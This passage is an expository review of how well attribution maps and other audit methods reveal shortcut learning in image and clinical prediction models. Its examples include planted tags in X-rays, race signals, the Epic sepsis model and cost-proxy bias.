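The other alternative ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If the auditor chooses a tagged test image, the most influential training images also tend to have tags, but she has to choose that image and then notice what the results have in common. A popular quality score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. This score went up for flawed models, so an auditor who relied on it would have had more confidence in them.

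### Whether people reject the flawed model

Similarity scores don't show what a person would conclude, so the team asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

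| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that had been told about the cues and used concept activation conclusively rejected the flawed models. Warning people helped little without a suitable test, since those who were warned but saw only predictions still gave the flawed model a 4.

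The maps may have had some effect. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model a point below the normal one, whether or not they knew about the cues, while people who saw only predictions and didn't know about the cues gave both models a 4. But a median of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a developer under pressure could easily take it as permission to release the model. A quarter of the participants also had no familiarity with machine learning, so a team of specialists might do better. The study did include a control group and a normal model, which the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues lacked.

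Clinicians did no better in a related experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, their diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps explaining those predictions, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant.

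These clinicians were treating one patient at a time and nobody had asked them to audit a model, so the result is weak evidence of how well a developer who studies thousands of maps would do. But it counts against the idea that a hospital can release an imperfect model and rely on heat maps to warn its doctors.

### Different maps, but no way to tell which is wrong

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps do not reveal a tag when the auditor doesn't know about it and has only untagged images. Their scores support this less clearly than they suggest. They count a method as failing on unknown cues when the flawed and normal models produce similar maps. For three of the four methods, the similarity scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across all the image types, which is weak. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced very similar maps.

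So for most methods, the two models' maps differed even on images without the tag. But a real auditor has no normal model to compare with the one under review. If she had one, she could release it instead. She has to decide whether a single map of a hand, with relevance scattered over the bones, looks wrong.

Even a side-by-side comparison might not help her, because two sound networks trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps. She would need to know how much the maps of sound models usually differ, and the published scores don't include that comparison, so a similarity of 0.37 could reflect either the shortcut or ordinary variation between training runs.

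In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) also criticize the scores themselves, objecting that they have no clear zero point and use different units for maps, concepts and training images. They demonstrated this with artificial explanations whose quality they could control. Readers could not have told from the scores that pure noise was useless. Noise got a known-cue score of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for an ideal heat map. On unknown cues, noise scored 0.996 and the ideal maps scored 0.991.

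This demonstration also has a weakness, because Cardozo and colleagues got a similarity of nearly 1 for two images of random noise, while Adebayo and colleagues had estimated less than 0.001. Differences in scaling may explain much of the gap, since the index contains small constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values. Whatever the cause, a single similarity score is weak evidence.

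### A classifier in place of the auditor

Cardozo and colleagues propose a more direct measure: how accurately can a trained classifier tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is flawed? If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}\big(E_{\text{flawed}},\, E_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed and clean models. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this ideal, so the team reported accuracy instead. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent.

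For each of three planted cues (a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. The table gives its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps. The "hardest images" had no cue and belonged to classes that the cue had never marked.

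| Cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest images | 3D scenes, all images | 3D scenes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On the 3D scenes, the classifier could almost always tell from the heat map of an image with no stripe, in a class unrelated to the stripe, whether the model had learned to use stripes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use. Influential training images did slightly better than heat maps on the flat shapes (79.5 to 88.7 percent) but worse on the 3D scenes. Concepts were mostly the weakest.

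This fits the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured. A shortcut seems to leave traces throughout a model's maps, but people can't recognize them. Cardozo and colleagues therefore consider their results more favorable to explanations than the earlier paper's, and suggest looking for ways to extract this information.

The cue was unknown only in a limited sense, however, because the team had trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models with the same flaw and 70 without it. An auditor would have to know the cue to build such a collection, and could then test for it by adding it to some images. The approach would be much more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognize a model that relies on surgical ink, but in the main experiments the team trained and tested each classifier on the same cue.

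### Planted cues in chest X-rays and text

Results from other data vary by method. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three kinds of cue in chest X-rays and tested five explanation methods, along with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own maps. They found that SHAP and Attri-Net could reliably identify the faulty models. No attribution method did as well on the hand and knee X-rays, but SHAP was not tested there. Because the researchers scored the maps against cues they had planted, they measured whether a map highlights a known cue, not whether a person with no suspicions would notice it.

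For text, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) planted artificial words that determined the label and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. Some of the most popular settings of these methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a simple method, the length of the gradient vector for each word, worked well for BERT, a widely used language model of the time. In Adebayo and colleagues' summary, how well a method works depends on the task, the cue and the dataset. To choose the right method, auditors would therefore need to know what kind of shortcut they were looking for.

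### What newer methods need in advance

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose methods meant to make audits depend less on a person noticing a strange attribution map. The methods differ in what they require of the auditor.

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Must she name the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Labels for a suspected attribute, a balanced training set, two extra models, aligned images | Yes, but not its location |
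| Shortcut groups | The same, plus correct answers for a set of test images | Yes, one attribute at a time |
| Training feature attribution | The training images and labels, the model's parameters, a test image to explain | No |
| Spectral Relevance Analysis | Enough images with and without the cue, and someone to interpret the clusters | No |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A generative model of the images, and a judge for the altered ones | No |

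*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts that people can't see, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model for detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays relies on the patient's sex. She trains one model to predict sex from the same kind of X-ray, and a second, balanced model to detect the fluid from data in which sex and disease are unrelated. OSCAR divides each model's attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then tests whether the audited model and the sex model favor the same regions, after controlling for what both share with the balanced model.

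The answer is a partial correlation. If $\rho_{TA}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited model $T$ and the attribute model $A$, and $B$ is the balanced model, then

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that both models have a correlation of 0.5 with the balanced model. If their correlation with each other is 0.25, their partial correlation after controlling for the balanced model is 0, because the balanced model accounts for all of their agreement. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.73, and something else must explain the remaining agreement.

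Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models trained to detect blond hair, fluid around the lungs, and Alzheimer's disease, with the training data skewed so that gender or sex nearly determined the label. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. When the team raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5 to 40 percent, the correlations fell toward zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. A probe of the models' internal features could not distinguish models that depended heavily on gender or sex from those that depended on it less. In one type of network, it predicted gender from faces with an AUC of 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one, because both models contained the information.

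The team then weakened the regions that OSCAR had linked to gender or sex and strengthened those linked to the task. On faces, one network's accuracy for its worst-served group rose from 21 to 75 percent, while it averaged 21 percent with shuffled maps. On X-rays, the same network improved only from 26 to 30 percent, and another got slightly worse. The regions evidently mattered for faces, but the evidence for X-rays is much weaker, perhaps because signs of sex are spread over the chest.

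OSCAR's significance test also probably exaggerates how unlikely a correlation is to arise by chance, because it shuffles the regions of an image as though they were independent, and neighboring regions tend to have similar importance. A more basic limitation is that the auditor must already have thought of sex as a possible cue, and anyone with labels for sex can compare the model's accuracy for men and women without OSCAR. OSCAR adds information about where the model may be finding the cue, which can help repair the model.

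**Shortcut groups.** OSCAR combines all images into one ranking, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) makes the same comparison for each image, then groups images with similar patterns. In one group of face images, the model was wrong about nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, a combination that was rare in the training data.

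Auditors can use such groups to decide which images to check first. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth of the ranked images contained well over a fifth of their errors on all five datasets.

It is less certain that the highlighted regions contain the shortcut. When Achara and colleagues covered the regions linked to the task, accuracy usually fell sharply, by 26.5 points for one network that classified birds. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut had little effect on that network's accuracy. If those regions had contained the shortcut, covering them should also have narrowed the gap between the groups on which the model performed best and worst, but the gap grew in most comparisons. Changing the model's internal features instead of the picture generally narrowed the gap.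 The maps can also highlight a region because both models rely on it less than expected, so highlighting does not always mean that the model used the region.

The method still examines one named attribute at a time. The researchers suggest first searching separately for groups with high error rates to find attributes worth testing. That would help with unknown cues, although auditors would then discover them from the errors rather than the maps.

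**Training feature attribution.** As the earlier example of the absent tag showed, a map of a test image can't highlight something that isn't in it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, avoid this problem by making maps of the training images. They first find the training images that most affected a given prediction, by comparing gradients with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$:

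$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\text{training image}),\; \nabla_\theta \ell(\text{test image})\big)$$

A high value of $S$ means that a training step that reduces the loss on the training image would also reduce it on the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels then shows which parts of that image are responsible for the connection.

In one test with a planted shortcut, every training picture of a sheep had a red square in the corner, and pictures of cows had none. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. GradCAM highlighted the sheep in one of these pictures, which did not reveal the cause of the error. The most influential training picture was a sheep with a red square, and its attribution map highlighted the square.

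This method is one of the few that can reveal a cue nobody has named from a test image that doesn't contain it. In the sheep example, however, the auditor began with a mistake by the model, which she would have seen only by testing pictures without the square. If her test pictures had come from the same source as the training pictures, she could still have explained a correct answer, but she would have had less reason to look. Outside auditors also rarely get a company's training data.

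Bacha and George also checked their maps on 1,000 pairs of small photographs. They kept only the 10 percent of a training image's pixels that scored highest on the map, then trained the model on them for one step. This reduced the loss on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for randomly chosen pixels. So the maps do contain information about influence, but the test doesn't show how often a person would find a shortcut with them.

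In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared ways of repairing models that use shortcuts. Many of these methods need to know which images contain the cue, so the researchers tested those methods with both the true labels and labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters attribution maps. They deliberately made the conditions harsh. Most datasets had only 800 training images, and the smallest groups, which broke the link between cue and label, had eight. Some shortcuts were also more complex than others. A watermark has a fixed place, but gender in a photograph of a face depends on many features, such as hair, chin and makeup, and the maps did not separate into clear clusters. The labels from clustering were therefore a poor substitute for the true ones.

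Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not need those labels, was the most consistently effective repair method. It alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, then asks a judge whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose a model is meant to detect smiles but relies on a watermark. If the altered image has a bolder watermark and the same unsmiling mouth, the judge marks the model's new answer as wrong, which exposes the shortcut.

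This test comes closer to what an auditor needs, because she only has to know what a smile looks like. But it is an intervention test in which the change is chosen based on the model's behavior, and it does not use an attribution map. It also requires a generator that can produce realistic changes. Large experiments can use an unbiased model as the judge, but a developer who had such a model would have little need for the audit.

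### What a flag or a clearance is worth

Most of these experiments report similarity scores, correlations or examples, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often an audit is wrong.

In an invented example, a company audits 100 models, 20 of which rely on a shortcut. The audit catches 70 percent of the flawed models and wrongly flags 30 percent of the sound ones.

| | Uses a shortcut | Sound | Total |
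|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Cleared | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 38 flagged models, 14 (about 37 percent) use the shortcut, compared with 20 percent of all 100 models. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for further tests, but not for scrapping a model. The developer now has 38 models to investigate instead of 100, and if the attribution map also highlights a possible cue, she can follow up with an intervention test.

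Wrongly cleared models are a bigger problem, because clearance usually ends the investigation. Six of the 62 cleared models, almost one in ten, still use a shortcut. The audit has roughly halved the risk, and what remains may be acceptable in a model that sorts holiday photographs but hardly in one that diagnoses collapsed lungs. For fewer than one in 100 cleared models to be flawed, with the same rate of false alarms, the audit would have to catch about 97 percent of the flawed ones.

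## Shortcuts that a map cannot show

The tags and stripes in the planted-cue experiments appeared in specific parts of the image, so a map could highlight them. Other shortcuts give a map nothing unusual to highlight. The cue may cover the whole image, or it may be an input that any doctor would call relevant but that is recorded too late to help. In other cases, every input is sound and the problem is the label.

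### Race in a chest X-ray

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary networks to predict self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays and got AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, although radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. On X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUCs were still 0.91 to 0.98.

The team could not find the cue that the networks used to recognize race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment also recognized race, so differences in equipment are an unlikely explanation.

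Next the researchers altered the images. The scores below for cropped images come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study.

| Change to the chest X-ray | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | 0.94–0.96 |
| One-ninth of the image removed | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one-ninth of the image kept | 0.60–0.88 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
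| Image blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Areas highlighted by the saliency map covered | 0.67 or higher |

In the cropping experiments, the team trained a new network for each crop. A network that saw only one of the three top squares scored 0.87 or 0.88. The bottom row contained the least information about race, with scores of 0.60 to 0.75. For the last three rows, the team used networks trained on intact images, so the scores may be lower partly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

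Some filters removed broad shapes from the X-rays and left only fine texture. Networks trained on these images still performed well when the filtering was much heavier than it took to stop the radiologists on the team from recognizing the images as X-rays.

Five radiologists also examined GradCAM maps of the race predictions. Gichoya and colleagues report that the maps were uninformative because no region consistently accounted for the predictions.

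We would expect this from a cue that appears almost everywhere. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of nine squares is visible and 0 if none are. Every square is equally useful, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/9 and the map is uniform. Covering any one square leaves the output unchanged, because the other eight are still visible. The map is accurate, but an auditor can't tell from it what the cue is.

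### Knee X-rays and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They chose these targets because a knee should contain no evidence about either. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, gives differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers as examples of the cues involved. A network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

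A network can produce such a score just by recognizing the source, as with the pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals, even if the difference between clinics is not large. As an invented example, suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of patients, and 60 percent avoid beans at one and 40 percent at the other. A network that recognizes only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.60, close to the real result for beans.

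The team preprocessed the images to try to remove the cues, with little success. Hill said that when they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. An auditor who removes a shortcut therefore has to repeat the audit on the retrained model.

These shortcuts were easy to recognize because the target was absurd. If the same network had predicted heart disease from a knee X-ray with an AUC of 0.73, many readers would have taken it for a discovery. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), an article on the language people use about AI, calls the study's saliency maps spurious. With a more plausible target, a reader might well have found a medical reason for whatever the maps highlighted.

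### Contrast and sharpness

Hospitals use different X-ray machines and different software, so their images differ in contrast and sharpness. A short calculation shows why a map has trouble with such a cue. Suppose a model ignores disease and simply measures contrast, as the variance of the brightness $x_i$ over $n$ pixels with mean $\bar{x}$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

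With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the score

$$IG_i = \frac{x_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})}{n}$$

If half the pixels have a brightness of 0.8 and half 0.2, the mean is 0.5. Each bright pixel scores $0.24/n$ and each dark one $-0.06/n$, and the scores sum to the variance, 0.09, as they should. Bones are bright in an X-ray, so this useless model's map would highlight the skeleton, which might reassure an auditor checking a fracture detector. The planted blur in the hand and knee X-rays caused a similar problem.

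In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) looked for these cues in the data instead of the model. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays randomly into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart can only learn contrast, because neither half shows disease. They trained a second kind of network on sharpness in the same way.

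They then ran these "shortcut detectives" on a collection of COVID-19 X-rays. If a network that detects only contrast can separate positive images from negative ones, contrast predicts the label. An AUC near 0.5 means it does not.

Before relying on the networks, the team tested them on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the team gave one class a different contrast or sharpness, the networks separated the classes perfectly.

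The AUC on COVIDx, a public collection from the makers of COVID-Net, was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images.

| Training data | AUC on the same source | AUC on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
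| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The classifier that scored perfectly was nearly useless elsewhere. Contrast and sharpness may not be the only reasons, because COVIDx could contain other shortcuts and the team did not retrain the classifier after equalizing these two cues.

A developer can run this check before training a model, and so before any attribution audit. But someone has to suspect contrast first, and a collection that passes may still contain other cues. One collection that passed came from the Valencia region, where DeGrave and colleagues had found that models learned cues that did not transfer.

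### Being able to extract a cue is not the same as using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race. A network trained to detect pneumonia has a different objective and might not use race. Banerjee and colleagues tested part of this by freezing a network trained to detect disease and training a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

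So a diagnostic network can retain information about race without being trained to, but this doesn't show that its diagnoses depend on race. Suppose a network computes two internal features, $h_1$ for fluid in the lungs and $h_2$ for race, and its diagnosis is $1 \times h_1 + 0 \times h_2$. A new final layer can read race from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy, although changing $h_2$ would never change a diagnosis.

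Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much of this information a network retained. Their method, ShorT, adds a second output that predicts the patient's age and trains the shared layers with the combined gradient

$$g = \nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the network retain more information about age, and a negative one removes it. For each dataset, the team trained 125 networks with different values of $\lambda$. They then checked whether those that retained more information about age also had larger differences in error rates between younger and older patients. If so, the network was probably using age as a shortcut.

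The team also strengthened or weakened the link between age and fluid around the lungs by dropping some patients from the training data.

- In the data with a stronger link, networks that were worse at predicting age were clearly fairer (rank correlation −0.67).
- In the original data, the relationship was weak (−0.22).
- In the balanced data, there was no significant relationship.

The networks predicted age about equally well, with a typical error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but their performance differed by about 1.6 percent per decade of age after balanced training and 47 percent after skewed training. An auditor who measured only how well the networks predicted age would have treated them alike. OSCAR's developers had the same difficulty when they tried to use a probe to detect reliance on gender.

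Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. Networks that retained more information about race were less fair (correlation 0.47), which is evidence that they used the information as well as retaining it. In a skin model, by contrast, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Changing how much age information the network retained had no significant effect on that gap, so the unfairness apparently had another cause.

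ShorT takes a lot of compute, and an outside auditor who can't retrain the model can't use it. It detects a shortcut only through its effect on the gap between groups, so it would miss one that harmed young and old patients equally.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) offers a less demanding screen that needs only a model's internal features and labels for the patients. It runs many detectors and counts how many flag a shortcut. This makes sense because individual detectors can be very unreliable. In simulated data with no shortcut, three detectors flagged one every time, but requiring seven of 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms.

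On chest X-rays, the detectors often found signs of sex, age and race, even among patients with the same diagnosis. The raw counts overstate this evidence because three of the 13 detectors always raise an alarm. In one hospital's data, five or six detectors flagged sex, including those three. Simple probes detected sex but missed race, which other detectors flagged. Cajas and colleagues accept that finding such information does not prove that a model relies on it.

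### Evidence that arrives too late

Hospital records contain a different kind of hidden cue. Sepsis, a life-threatening condition that can follow an infection, is less deadly when treated early. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a records system used by many American hospitals, calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance using only the scores available before certain events.

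| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | Not reported | 5.9% |
| Before any sign of testing or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs in the bottom row were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate measurements. Of the alerts that came before any of these orders, 5 percent were correct, about the same as choosing patients at random.

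Testing a model only on data from before sepsis begins may not be strict enough, because doctors usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria. In 84.8 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had already placed at least one relevant order, such as a blood culture, by then. Among patients who had a blood culture, the order typically came 46 minutes before the criteria were met.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 p.m. and orders a blood culture. At 2:20 the model recalculates its score, and evidence of the doctor's suspicion pushes it over the alert threshold. At 2:46 the patient meets the criteria. The usual evaluation counts this as a correct prediction made 26 minutes early, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

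This prediction could easily pass an attribution audit. Much of it would be attributed to the order, and a clinician would find that reasonable, since patients who need blood cultures or antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. Better attribution would not help, because Epic's model is a form of logistic regression, and anyone with its weights could already calculate exactly how much each input contributed. The problem is when the input became available, which the attribution score does not include.

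A good way for an auditor to find leaked cues in records would be to use attribution to list the most important inputs, then ask who enters each one and when. Kamran and colleagues needed neither this method nor the model's weights, because the stored scores and the times of the orders were enough.

Their results do not show that the model relied entirely on doctors' decisions. Less information is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To measure this, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Most of Epic's drop could be due to the earlier time, and only the remainder suggests reliance on orders. The team also used each patient's highest score in the period, and a shorter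 period gives fewer chances for a high score, which may help explain why Epic's AUC fell below 0.5.

In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said they suspected that the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Whatever the cause, the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted, and that matters more to a hospital.

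Epic disputes the wider conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model in other clinical workflows and found that it benefited patients. In response to an earlier critical study, Epic told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

The Michigan team had tested an older version of the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Epic said hospitals using its updated version had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65 in a review of outside studies of Epic's tools, which TechTarget reported on in 2026.

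Comparing patients' outcomes gives better evidence of usefulness. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers 101,138 hospital encounters before and after one health system made Epic's scores visible to clinicians. Afterward, 1.21 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with 1.82 percent expected from a statistical model of the earlier period. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5 percent compared with 47.0 percent.

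These figures favor Epic, but the study had no comparison hospital, and the later period covered only about four months, from August to December. Sepsis was also less common in that period, so the patients may have been healthier. The abstract does not identify the version of the model.

To restrict an evaluation to earlier data, someone has to decide which event marks the start of a doctor's suspicion, and an order is only a rough sign of it. The definition of sepsis also matters, since Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy and warning time of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with it.

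### Hip fractures and the hospital's routine

A doctor's suspicion can also leave traces in an image. A patient with a suspected fracture may get an urgent X-ray on a particular machine, and a network that recognizes the machine can use it to predict the fracture.

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital had produced the image. The network that predicted the scanner model had an AUC of 1.00. The network that predicted whether the X-ray had been ordered as urgent had an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.78 for fractures.

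The perfect score in this study was for recognizing the scanner from the image. *SHORTKIT-ML* wrongly cites the study as showing that the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. A network can recognize the scanner perfectly even if the scanner is a poor predictor of fractures.

To find out how much the fracture detector depended on such facts, the researchers matched the test patients so that those with and without fractures were similar in other respects.

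| Test patients | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.78 |
| Matched on patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

After full matching, the detector did about as well as guessing. This is strong evidence that it had learned little about fractures themselves, and the team found it without knowing which pixels identified the scanner.

Matching works only for recorded facts, and it discards patients who have no match. It can also discard real evidence. If fractures at a hospital mostly happen to frail patients, matching on frailty leaves a harder and less typical set of cases, so we should expect even a sound model to lose some accuracy.

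### When the label is the shortcut

Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The software's developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict the cost of care.

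Cost is a plausible label proxy for illness because sick people usually cost more to treat. But for the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it still underestimated how sick Black patients were.

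Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year for patients with good access to care and $1,500 for those with poor access. A program that admits patients with predicted costs of at least $9,000 would accept patients with good access if they had five illnesses, but those with poor access would need six.

An attribution audit of this model would find that it relies on past spending, diagnoses and medications, all of which belong in an estimate of a patient's needs. The model uses them correctly to predict the target its developers chose, and attribution scores cannot show that they should have chosen a different one.

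Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing outcomes, counting chronic illnesses among patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When the researchers worked with the developer on a label that combined health and cost, the disparity fell by 84 percent.

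The choice of outcome was crucial, because comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have revealed little wrong. An auditor needs a measure of what the developers care about, but developers often choose a proxy because that measure is hard to obtain. Comparing groups also requires records of who belongs to each one.

In an older case, reading a model did help. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the rule to decide who could go home, it would have withheld the care that made those patients safer.

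The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might contain other rules of this kind that they couldn't see. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with a model that people can read:

$$\text{log odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

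Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one input changes the predicted risk, and the last term covers selected pairs of inputs. Because the prediction is a sum of these terms, a doctor can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk and remove or correct it before anyone uses the model.

Attribution scores might also have exposed the asthma rule, since asthma would have received a negative score for many patients. Reading the model revealed the problem because the rule contradicted what doctors know. In the cost model, higher past spending raised the predicted need, as a doctor would expect, so a readable version would probably have passed inspection.

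### Editing the image

For cues in images, another option is an intervention test. An auditor can easily remove a tag from an image, but not an enlarged heart. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder kind of change with a generative model, which adds the disease named in a short text prompt to a real chest X-ray while trying to keep the rest of the patient's anatomy the same.

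The team used it to look for a shortcut that an external test could easily miss. Very sick patients often have several diseases at once, so a model might learn to raise its estimate for every disease whenever it detects one. They added single diseases to normal X-rays and measured how the predictions for the other diseases changed.

All four models tested reacted to diseases they were not supposed to detect. Ark+, the less affected of the two large general-purpose models, raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points when a lung mass was added to the X-ray. For one of the smaller models, the team compared saliency maps from before and after the edits. The maps highlighted the added disease even when the prediction was for a different one. They were much easier to interpret with a pair of images that differed in a known way.

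Adding edited images to the training data reduced the problem and improved accuracy on most diseases. But each edited image contained only one added disease, and the retraining replaced the original shortcut with a weaker one in the opposite direction. The retrained model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

The test is only as reliable as the edits. Two radiologists judged about 93 percent of 800 edited X-rays realistic, and for the six diseases that the team kept, the requested disease appeared in 89 to 99 percent of the images. However, for most of the other diseases, 35 to 50 percent of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, and for fluid in the lungs, 92 percent did. If a model's estimate for an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the model may be correctly detecting one.

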